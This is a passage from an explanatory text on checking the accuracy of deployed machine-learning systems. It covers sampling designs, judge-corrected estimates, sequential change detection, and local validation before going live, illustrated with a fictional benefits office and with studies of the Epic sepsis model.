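When an alarm goes off, it is better to investigate before retraining the system or switching it off. A fault in the data is the easiest cause to rule out. If recorded wages drop suddenly, claimants may be earning less, or the scanning software may be misreading payslips, as in the earlier example. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a real change and a data fault can produce the same shift but affect the model differently. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older cases with known answers. In experiments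 with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. The office can do a simpler check for scanning errors by comparing 20 payslips with the scanned text.

If the data are sound, the next step is for staff to decide some of the new cases. Rabanser and colleagues recommend checking those that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently assigns to the current window. In their experiments, this required answers for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample, and it separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. Kore and colleagues propose using alarms to decide when to pay for a fresh evaluation. This saves money where answers are expensive, but an office that checked cases only after an alarm would never find the April rule change, so it also needs some routine checks.

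An alarm can also show that the routine checks have gone out of date. If the office still filled its monthly sample with 70% standard claims after the mix had moved to 50/25/25, the sample would go on showing about 95% accuracy while the true figure was 93%. The office should bring the sample into line with the new mix and reweight its benchmark results in the same way. (A later section covers how far one can predict accuracy for a different mix of cases.)

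Suppose caseworkers decide 100 recent self-employed claims. If the system's drafts were right on 84, it is handling such claims about as well as it did at release, when it got 85% right, and the problem is that their number has risen from 1,000 to 2,500 a month. The office might send more of them straight to experienced staff. If the drafts were right on only 70, the drop is too large to put down to chance, and the system has also become less accurate on these claims.

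## Measuring accuracy in live use from a sample of checked cases

To measure how often the system is wrong on current claims, the benefits office has a caseworker decide 200 of them a month without seeing the system's drafts. These claims are only 2% of the caseload, so it matters which ones the office picks and how it uses the results.

### Which cases to check

The simplest method is to pick claims at random, so that each of the month's 10,000 claims has the same chance of selection. If 10 of the 200 drafts checked are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way. That gives a range of about 200 to 800 wrong drafts for the month.

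A random sample of 200 claims will include only about 20 from self-employed people, so the margin for that group is nearly 16 points. As with the benchmark, the office can check more of these claims and reweight the results, which is called *stratified sampling*. With 80 standard, 40 variable-income and 80 self-employed claims, the margin for self-employed claims falls to about 8 points, while the margin for the whole caseload rises only from 3.0 to 3.2 points.

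### How many checked cases it takes to notice a rise

Suppose the office wants to know whether the error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (statisticians call this 80% power). The usual formula for a one-sided test is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 7%, this gives (0.359 + 0.214) ÷ 0.02 = 28.6, and squaring that gives about 820 checked claims.

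| Rise in the error rate | Checked claims needed | Time to collect them | Extra wrong drafts in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, 5% to 7% | 820 | 4 months at 200 a month | 800 |
| All claims, 5% to 10% | 150 | 3 weeks at 200 a month | 375 |
| Self-employed claims, 15% to 35% | 25 | 10 days at 80 a month | 60 |

The first and last rows both describe a fault that adds 200 wrong drafts a month. In the last row, all 200 are for self-employed claims, as happened after the April rule change, and an office that looks at this type separately needs far fewer checks to notice the fault. The Bonferroni correction for testing the three types separately raises the number of checks from 25 to about 34.

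Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found a similar effect when monitoring the quality of language-model outputs. A single test across all topics never detected a mild decline within one topic, even when a strong model judge scored 30% of the outputs. Separate tests for each topic did detect it with the same amount of scoring.

### Combining a model judge with checked cases

A model judge can score all 10,000 drafts. However, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, scores from a judge alone are biased, and a small checked sample alone gives a noisy estimate. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. It takes the judge's average over the unchecked cases and corrects it by the judge's average error on the checked ones:

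estimated error rate = share of unchecked drafts the judge marks wrong + (share of checked drafts that are wrong − share of checked drafts the judge marks wrong)

Suppose the judge marks 10% of the 9,800 unchecked drafts wrong. Among the 200 checked drafts it marks 17 wrong (8.5%), while the caseworker finds 11 wrong (5.5%). The estimate is

10% + (5.5% − 8.5%) = 7%

The judge was too harsh by 3 points on the checked claims, so the office subtracts 3 points from the judge's figure for the unchecked claims. If the checked claims are a random sample and the judge scores both groups the same way, the estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

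A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

variance = (variance of the judge's marks ÷ number of unchecked cases) + (variance of the judge's errors ÷ number of checked cases)

With 9,800 unchecked claims the first term is negligible, so the judge helps only if its errors vary less from claim to claim than the drafts' actual correctness does. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong drafts but also 5% of right ones. Because right drafts are 19 times as common as wrong ones, this produces many false flags, and the variance is about 18% larger than if the office had ignored the judge.

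The solution is to give the judge a weight, w:

estimated error rate = error rate on checked drafts + w × (share of unchecked drafts the judge marks wrong − share of checked drafts the judge marks wrong)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for this judge is about 0.44, so the estimate becomes 5.5% + 0.44 × 1.5% ≈ 6.2%. Chen and colleagues show that with the best weight, and many more unchecked cases than checked ones, the number of checks needed falls by a fraction of about r². Here r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. The table applies their formulas to four invented judges, when 5% of drafts are wrong:

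| Wrong drafts the judge catches | Right drafts it flags | Agreement with caseworkers | r² | Checks needed to detect a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 98% | 0.63 | 300 |
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 0.33 | 550 |
| 40% | 5% | 92% | 0.09 | 740 |
| None | None | 95% | 0 | 820 |

The last judge never flags anything, so it saves no checks, even though it agrees with the caseworkers on 95% of drafts. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to a judge's usefulness here. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time when choosing the better of two models' responses, but the correlation was only 0.18. By the rule of thumb, such a judge would save about 3% of the human labels.

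In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on machine translation, using datasets in which people had already scored every text. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to recover the true difference between two translation systems. With one language model as judge, 95% confidence intervals from its scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. However, the standard significance test could raise too many false alarms when human scores were few. The benefits office should be wary of this, because its 200 checked claims contain only about ten errors.

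The office also has to estimate the best weight from the same few checks. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data with n checked cases, one version of the method gives a better estimate than the checked cases alone only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n/2 − 2). This threshold is 0.35 with 20 checked cases and 0.10 with 200.

An older correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, works from the judge's known error rates:

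true error rate = (share flagged − share of right drafts flagged) ÷ (share of wrong drafts caught − share of right drafts flagged)

For the judge in the example, this gives (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 6.7%. The formula needs no new checks each month, but it is reliable only while the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that hadn't been updated for the April rule change would pass drafts that the change had made wrong, so the formula would miss the rise in errors, while fresh checks would detect it.

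The judge can also help to choose which claims to check. At the baseline, a judge that flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones flags 875 drafts a month. About 46% of these are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. If the caseworker checks 60 flagged drafts and 140 others, and the office weights the two groups by their true sizes, the margin of error falls from 3.0 percentage points to 1.9. Without the weighting, the estimated error rate would be about 14%. However, the 140 unflagged drafts will contain only one or two errors, and each error adds 65 wrong drafts to the monthly estimate.

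### Estimating accuracy with no checked cases

If ground truth takes months to arrive, an organisation may want to estimate accuracy without checking any current cases. One method uses the model's confidence, which is the probability that many models attach to each answer. If those probabilities were accurate, their average would equal the model's accuracy. A model that assigned 90% to half its answers and 98% to the other half would then be right 94% of the time.

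Neural networks are often overconfident, so analysts adjust the probabilities on older cases with known answers until average confidence matches accuracy, and apply the same adjustment to new cases. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that using the same adjustment for every class works badly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. In tests on photographs and medical images, it reduced the error in performance estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks. They mainly studied changes in how the images were taken, which don't change the right answer for each image.

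Another method, importance weighting, reuses old checked cases and gives more weight to those that resemble current ones. The benefits office did a simple version of this when its mix of claims changed to 50/25/25. It applied the old rates to the new shares and correctly estimated 93% accuracy.

A third method compares models. If two models give different answers to a claim, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 8% of claims, their error rates must add up to at least 8%, so their average error rate is at least 4%. Disagreement doesn't set a similar upper limit, because both models can give the same wrong answer. The D3M method of Nguyen and colleagues, described in the previous section, also uses disagreement, but only to raise an alarm, not to estimate accuracy.

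Leest and colleagues note that methods for estimating performance without current answers commonly assume that p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, has not changed. After the April rule change, the benefits system's confidence scores would be the same as in March. A second model trained on the old rules would make the same mistakes, and the old checked cases would have out-of-date answers. All three methods would still give an estimate of about 95% accuracy when the true figure was 93%.

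These methods can also fail when the rules stay the same. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Guillory and colleagues, who found that accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence got worse under natural shifts in the data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) used data about linked items, such as products, to test estimates based on confidence and on disagreement. On two real datasets, both could greatly overestimate accuracy. An office can test such an estimate against its own checks. If the method predicts 95% accuracy and caseworkers find that 176 of 200 drafts are right (88%), the office should not rely on the method.

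### How the system's decisions affect the evidence

Many organisations check accuracy against answers that come out of their ordinary work, but the system's decisions affect which cases they get answers for. Suppose the benefits system drafts 8,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals a month, and 300 of the approvals and 200 of the refusals are wrong. The office audits claims in payment but reviews a refusal only if the claimant appeals. Its audits show an error rate of 300 ÷ 8,000, or about 3.8%. If the number of wrongful refusals then doubles to 400, the true error rate rises from 5% to 7%, but the audits still show about 3.8%.

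The office can solve this by including refusals in its random sample, although a caseworker may have to ask some claimants for more evidence. A lender has a harder problem, because an applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it. The lender would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

Treating the office's issued decision as ground truth is also a mistake, because the caseworker saw the draft first. In the earlier example, rushed caseworkers corrected only 100 of the 500 wrong drafts and made 95 correct ones wrong. An office that counted changed drafts as errors would find 195 errors and report 98% accuracy.

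In medicine, acting on a prediction can stop it from coming true. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of extra care that keeps patients from returning to hospital, which then leads the model to underestimate their risk. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of readmission, and extra care reduces this to 20%. About 20 return, so the model seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, it will rate similar patients as lower risk. Those patients may then lose the extra care, and readmissions will go back up to about 40 in 100.

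Checking more records does not solve this, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. A hospital can compare patients who received extra care with similar patients who did not, but staff probably had reasons for treating the two groups differently. If doctors are unsure whether the extra care works, a randomised trial would give a fairer comparison. Dolin and colleagues leave this kind of causal analysis to future work.

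### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

The sample-size formula assumes that the office collects its cases and tests them once. If it runs a new test at the 5% level every week on a system that never changes, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

Staff who have investigated several false alarms may pay less attention to a real one. Weekly tests are also poor at detecting small changes, because each one uses only that week's evidence. If a caseworker checks 50 claims a week, the test raises an alarm only if at least six have errors. If the true error rate is 7%, that happens in only about 14% of weeks.

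The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) method, which dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, adds up the evidence from week to week. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the one-sided form, which in simpler notation is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and S starts at 0. The allowance k lies between the number of errors expected at the baseline and the number expected after the rise that the office wants to detect. For 50 claims, those numbers are 2.5 and 3.5, so k is 3. Each week the office adds the new errors to the running total and subtracts 3. If the result is negative, it resets the total to 0, so that a run of good weeks does not build up credit that could hide a later decline. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, in this example 8:

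| Week | Errors in 50 claims | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 + 5 − 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 + 3 − 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 + 5 − 3 | 8 (alarm) |

No single week had six errors, so a weekly test would have raised no alarm. If errors are independent, this threshold gives a false alarm about once every three years on average and detects a rise to 7% after about 14 weeks. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but detect a rise more slowly.

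The right threshold is hard to choose. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor a measure of unfairness between groups of patients in 48 runs with clinical risk models. At the middle of three thresholds, CUSUM missed the change in 8 runs and raised 27 false alarms, all in 5 runs. *KAISEN* recommends no default because the choice depends on how much a delay harms patients and how much work each false alarm creates.

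### Tests that allow continuous checking

Newer *anytime-valid* tests allow an office to look at the results after every case, for as long as it likes, without exceeding a fixed chance of ever raising a false alarm. One way to understand them is as a series of bets. The office starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each checked claim that the error rate is 7% rather than 5%. A wrong draft multiplies its money by 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4, and a right one by 0.93 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.979. If the error rate is still 5%, the bet is fair:

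0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1

By Ville's inequality (1939), someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The office therefore raises an alarm at £20. If the error rate is 7% from the start, the alarm takes about 800 checked claims on average, or four months at 200 a month.

The office usually loses money while the system works well, which delays detection if accuracy later falls. After 2,000 checked claims at a 5% error rate, it will typically have about a tenth of a penny left. If the error rate then rises to 7%, the office needs about 2,600 more checked claims, or 13 months, to reach £20. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, solves this by spreading the initial stake over bets that start at different times, though later bets get smaller stakes and so need stronger evidence. Another method, e-CUSUM, restarts from £1 whenever the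 total falls below it. With restarts, the office can limit only how often false alarms happen on average. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes detectors that restart from a single continuing bet, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Farran compared detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The results for three of them were:

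| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Mean delay, sudden change | Mean delay, gradual change | Mean delay, local change that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's anytime-valid monitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 27 cases | 115 cases |
| Drift Detection Method | 9.2% | 405 cases | 666 cases | 2,050 cases |

ADWIN, which compares older and newer cases in a window of varying length, did best in this experiment. But its false-alarm guarantee covers only one window at a time, so false alarms can accumulate over a longer period. With default settings, the Page–Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams.

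Li tested detectors on a different problem, a model judge that changes without notice, which can look like a change in the system. Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. The system cannot affect these outputs, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each of two kinds of text, and replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through:

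| Test | False alarms when nothing changed (assistant replies, summaries) | New judge detected (assistant replies, summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated test at the 5% level | 75%, 67% | Not reliable, because of the false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley, tuned on unchanged streams | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Anytime-valid test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The anytime-valid test took a median of about 500 items to detect the new judge on assistant replies and 555 on summaries, because the change in scores was small. For a much larger artificial change, it took 120 and 140 items, respectively.

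An anytime-valid test can be slower or less sensitive than a method whose assumptions are stronger but correct. In simulations for *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a CUSUM detector that was given the true new error rate in advance detected 92% of changes, while the anytime-valid monitor detected 60%. This comparison favours CUSUM, because a real office would not know the new error rate in advance.

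A monitor can combine continuous checking with prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on a small language model that answered questions, with one checked and 15 unchecked answers at each step. The error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only checked answers. Its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. When a stronger model labelled the unchecked answers, the combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 450. In a separate test on images, a monitor with no checked cases never raised an alarm.

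Both of Zhang and colleagues' monitors track the average error since monitoring began, an approach they take from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). This avoids alarms over brief rises in error but makes the monitors slow to detect a lasting rise after a long period of low error. If the benefits office has 5% error for ten months and then 7%, the average will take another ten months to reach 6%. The office could restart the average at fixed intervals, with a stricter alarm level to allow for the extra tests.

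Some monitors also have to ignore changes that the model did not cause. In a recession, more borrowers default whatever the quality of a bank's credit model. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes an anytime-valid test that takes each month's number of defaults as given and examines which loans defaulted. The test can therefore detect when the model gets worse at telling risky loans from safe ones, without raising an alarm just because defaults have increased. But a bank that needs accurate forecasts of total losses would have to monitor the number of defaults separately.

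### The case for formal tests in health care

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for AI in health care. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review looked at gaps in reporting, so some of the other tools may have had unreported plans.

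Dolin and colleagues object that clinicians usually check performance by hand, at irregular intervals, and look only at averages, so a decline may harm patients before clinicians notice it. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use formal hypothesis tests with known error rates. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen, then looks for the patients most affected so that it can concentrate its checks on them. The early stages still require some checked cases to detect concept drift.

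They propose two tests of performance. The first is whether accuracy has fallen from its baseline by more than a tolerated amount, and the second is whether it is below a fixed minimum. The second matters if a hospital sets a new baseline with every upgrade. A tool that loses 1.5 points at each of four upgrades would stay within a 2-point tolerance each time, but its accuracy would fall from 95% to 89%. A further test checks which patients the tool gets wrong, since errors can move from one group to another while overall accuracy stays the same.

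Dolin and colleagues also consider alternatives. A model that keeps learning from new cases can adapt quickly but needs a steady supply of correct answers, and regulators would find it hard to audit a model that is always changing. Bayesian methods for detecting changes depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which check whether new cases look like a continuation of the old ones, assume that the order of cases doesn't matter. In hospitals it often does, because treatments and patients change over time.

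The argument for known error rates is strong, but this is a position paper and does not test whether such monitoring improves care. It covers only predictive models, not chatbots or other generative systems. The proposed tests assume that a tool is still acceptable until the evidence shows otherwise, which favours the tool when there is little evidence. For example, a clinic with 50 checked cases would have only about a 14% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%.

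A regulator could instead require evidence that accuracy is still above the minimum. If a tool's true accuracy is 95%, a clinic would need about 180 checked cases for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 90%. Small clinics might have to pool their results to reach that number, but a pooled figure could hide a clinic where the tool works badly.

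## Testing a system in a new place or with new users

An organisation that adopts a system already used elsewhere has no baseline of its own, because the existing figures describe other organisations' cases. It also lacks a baseline when it gives a familiar system a new population, language or task. *Local validation* means testing a system on an organisation's own cases before its staff rely on it. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends testing the system on past local cases first, then running it in shadow mode before going live.

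Suppose a second benefits office, which receives 2,000 claims a month, wants to adopt the first office's system. Of its claims, 30% are standard, 20% involve variable income and 50% come from self-employed people.

### Predicting accuracy from the new mix

The second office first compares its claims with those on which the system was tested. The drift tests described earlier work for this too, with the first office's claims as the reference window. The population stability index is about 0.98, far above the usual alarm level of 0.25. The office then applies the first office's accuracy rates to its own mix:

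0.30 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.93 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.902

This prediction of about 90% is less certain than the original 95% because it depends heavily on a few claims. Each self-employed claim in a proportional benchmark now counts five times as much as before (50% ÷ 10%). With the first office's proportional set of 400 claims, which has only 40 self-employed claims, the margin of error grows from 2.1 points to 5.7. With the set of 500 that includes 200 self-employed claims, the margin is 2.8 points.

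Importance weighting, mentioned in the previous section, applies the same idea to cases of any kind:

weight for x = p(x) in the new place ÷ p(x) in the old place

Large weights make any estimate unstable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises the weights to a chosen power, with a low power pulling them all towards 1. If the second office used the square roots of its weights, it would predict 93%. That figure is steadier but biased towards the first office's mix of claims, so testing more self-employed claims is better where the office has the resources.

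Reweighting also can't show how a system will perform on kinds of case that never came up in the old place. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model for predicting whether people are employed that was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper's method compares the two states only on the kinds of people common to both, and attributes the rest of the drop in accuracy to differences in who lives there. Refitting the model with reweighted West Virginia data may help if Maryland just has more people of a kind the model often gets wrong, but if it has people of a kind that was almost absent from the training data, somebody has to collect data on them.

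Missing results also make a model's errors harder to estimate. A hospital has a blood-test result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, and they are probably sicker than the rest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) took models trained at one hospital and estimated how large their errors would be at three others. For BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, an estimate that ignored the change in patients was significantly lower at two of the three hospitals than one that corrected for both the change in patients and the missing tests. For several other outcomes, the corrections made little difference. The corrected estimate is still a prediction, so a hospital would need to check it.

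### Checking the prediction in shadow mode

The second office now runs the system on live claims and hides the drafts from its caseworkers, who decide the claims as usual. Caseworkers sometimes make mistakes, so a second caseworker independently decides a random sample of 500 claims, and a third settles any disagreement. The system's drafts are right on 420 of the 500, or 84%, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. This is 6 points below the prediction, which is more than the combined margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

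*Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that shadow mode can also show how many alerts a system produces under live conditions, which past records may not reveal. An evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began in shadow mode, with the software's output hidden from radiologists. The team used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

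*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025 that ran medical AI in its intended setting without affecting care. Nearly all reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer reported the most important check, which is comparing the outputs with ground truth established on site. There were no formal guidelines for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), although a group called Project CANAIRI was developing some.

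Shadow mode cannot show how staff will respond to the output. The second office's caseworkers may miss more wrong drafts than the first office's do, and the office can learn this only by letting some of them use the system.

### How much of the loss comes from the mix

The system has lost 11 points in moving from the first office to the second. The office can split that loss in two:

accuracy lost = loss from the new mix at the old rates + loss from the new rates at the new mix

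95 − 84 = (95 − 90.2) + (90.2 − 84) = 4.8 + 6.2

The mix explains about five points. The other six suggest that the relation between cases and right answers is different in the second office, which is concept drift across places instead of over time. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use the same split and then look for the groups in which either part is large. For the second office, the sample gives:

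| Type of claim | Sample | Accuracy at first office | Accuracy at second office | Share of the 6.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150 | 97% | 96% | 0.3 |
| Variable income | 100 | 93% | 92% | 0.2 |
| Self-employed | 250 | 85% | 73.6% | 5.7 |

Nearly all of the unexplained loss is in self-employed claims, so the caseworkers read the 66 that the system got wrong. They find that 30 involve a supplement that only the second office's region pays. If the system had applied the rule for that supplement correctly, it would have been right on 450 of the 500 claims, or 90%, as the office predicted.

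The split depends on how finely the office describes its cases. Suppose instead that there was no local supplement, but most self-employed claimants at the second office were farmers with seasonal incomes, whom the system had always handled badly. The same six points would then come from the mix of cases, and reweighting by occupation as well as type would have predicted them. Adding local rules to the guidance would not help.

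A difference in how two places record their data can also be mistaken for a difference between their people. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average. In one group, which made up 42% of the new hospital's patients, the change in patient characteristics alone seemed to reduce accuracy by 15.4 points. The number of earlier emergency visits seemed to be the main cause, but the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the change in characteristics no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

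### Results by group

Finding the affected group also makes it possible to repair the system without harming others. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then used it in Louisiana. They compared retraining the model for everyone with changing it only for the group where its performance had dropped most. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the original model scored 0.69, the fully retrained version 0.73 and the targeted version 0.75. Full retraining made predictions worse for some people. In the group it harmed most, the retrained version scored 0.42 and the targeted version 0.66. That group was small and both estimates were very uncertain, but the result is good reason to recheck every group after a repair.

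The second office should therefore choose groups before the trial begins, for example by age, disability and language as well as type of claim. If 5% of its claimants have a disability that affects how they fill in the form, a random sample of 500 will include about 25 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be about 14 points. To reduce that margin, the office would have to sample the group more heavily, as it did with self-employed people in the benchmark.

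### Setting a local baseline and going live

The first office's baseline of 95% would be useless at the new office, because the system would fall below it every month even if nothing changed. Accepting 84% as the new baseline would be worse, because the new office would be treating a fault it could fix as normal. It needs to decide how much error it will tolerate before it records a baseline from its own results.

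The office could start with standard and variable-income claims, for which the system is almost as accurate as at the first office. About 56 of 1,000 drafts a month would then be wrong, compared with 320 of 2,000 if the office included self-employed claims straight away. Meanwhile, a technician would add the rules on the regional supplement, and the office would test the change in shadow mode on new self-employed claims. The 250 claims it has already checked are no longer a fair test, because staff used them to find the fault.

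If accuracy on new claims reaches about 85%, the office can add this type of claim, record 90% as its overall baseline and set a threshold for each type. It then starts the monthly checks described in the previous section.

### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

The best-known failure of this kind involved a model that warns hospitals about patients at risk of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to a severe infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019.

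Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays, and at the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still flagged 6,971 patients, or 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

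The gap was only partly due to the move to a new hospital. The researchers also used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health authorities use, and they excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its high scores only reflected what doctors already suspected. Both choices make the comparison with Epic's figure less direct, but they were reasonable, because a warning is little use to a doctor who has already begun treatment.

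Later studies found that the Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals. In one, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to mid-2022, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Across outside evaluations, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

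### The second version and local alert levels

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each health system can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after they had trained the model locally and begun using it. For comparison, they found the score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

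| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the alert level still had to be set locally, even after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's 14, its staff would have faced more false alerts.

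The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis before their blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because the model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of cases there (0.70 × 0.60), compared with about 54% at Emory. The same software would give usable warnings in fewer cases at a hospital that draws blood more slowly.

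Because the model was already in use, its alerts may have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the model in shadow mode at nine Massachusetts-based Mass General Brigham hospitals. Their study covered 198,494 encounters over about five and a half months in 2024. With the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital comparing its own result with a published one therefore needs to check that both use the same definition.

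The results by group were also revealing. These figures use the definition on which the hospitals had trained the model:

| Patients | Encounters | Had sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |

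The overall AUROC is higher than that for admitted patients partly because it is easy to tell a very sick patient from someone who soon goes home. A hospital with many minor emergency visits could therefore report a better AUROC than a specialist centre, even if the model did equally well on the patients doctors worry about most. This may explain some of the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted less than about five hours.

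### Chatbots in a new language or country

Local validation is harder for a system that writes free text, because its cases don't fall into a short list of types that can be reweighted. Such a system probably needs local validation at least as much, since the small models in Seegmiller and Preum's experiments usually performed worse than models trained on local requests.

Suppose 200 of the second office's claimants each month write in a language that the first office never receives. Translating the first office's benchmark would show whether the system can read the language, but not whether it can cope with how these claimants write, because translators tend to tidy up spelling, slang and sentences that switch between languages. Simulated claimants are also a doubtful substitute for real ones, because Seshadri and colleagues found them least reliable for speakers of some varieties of English.

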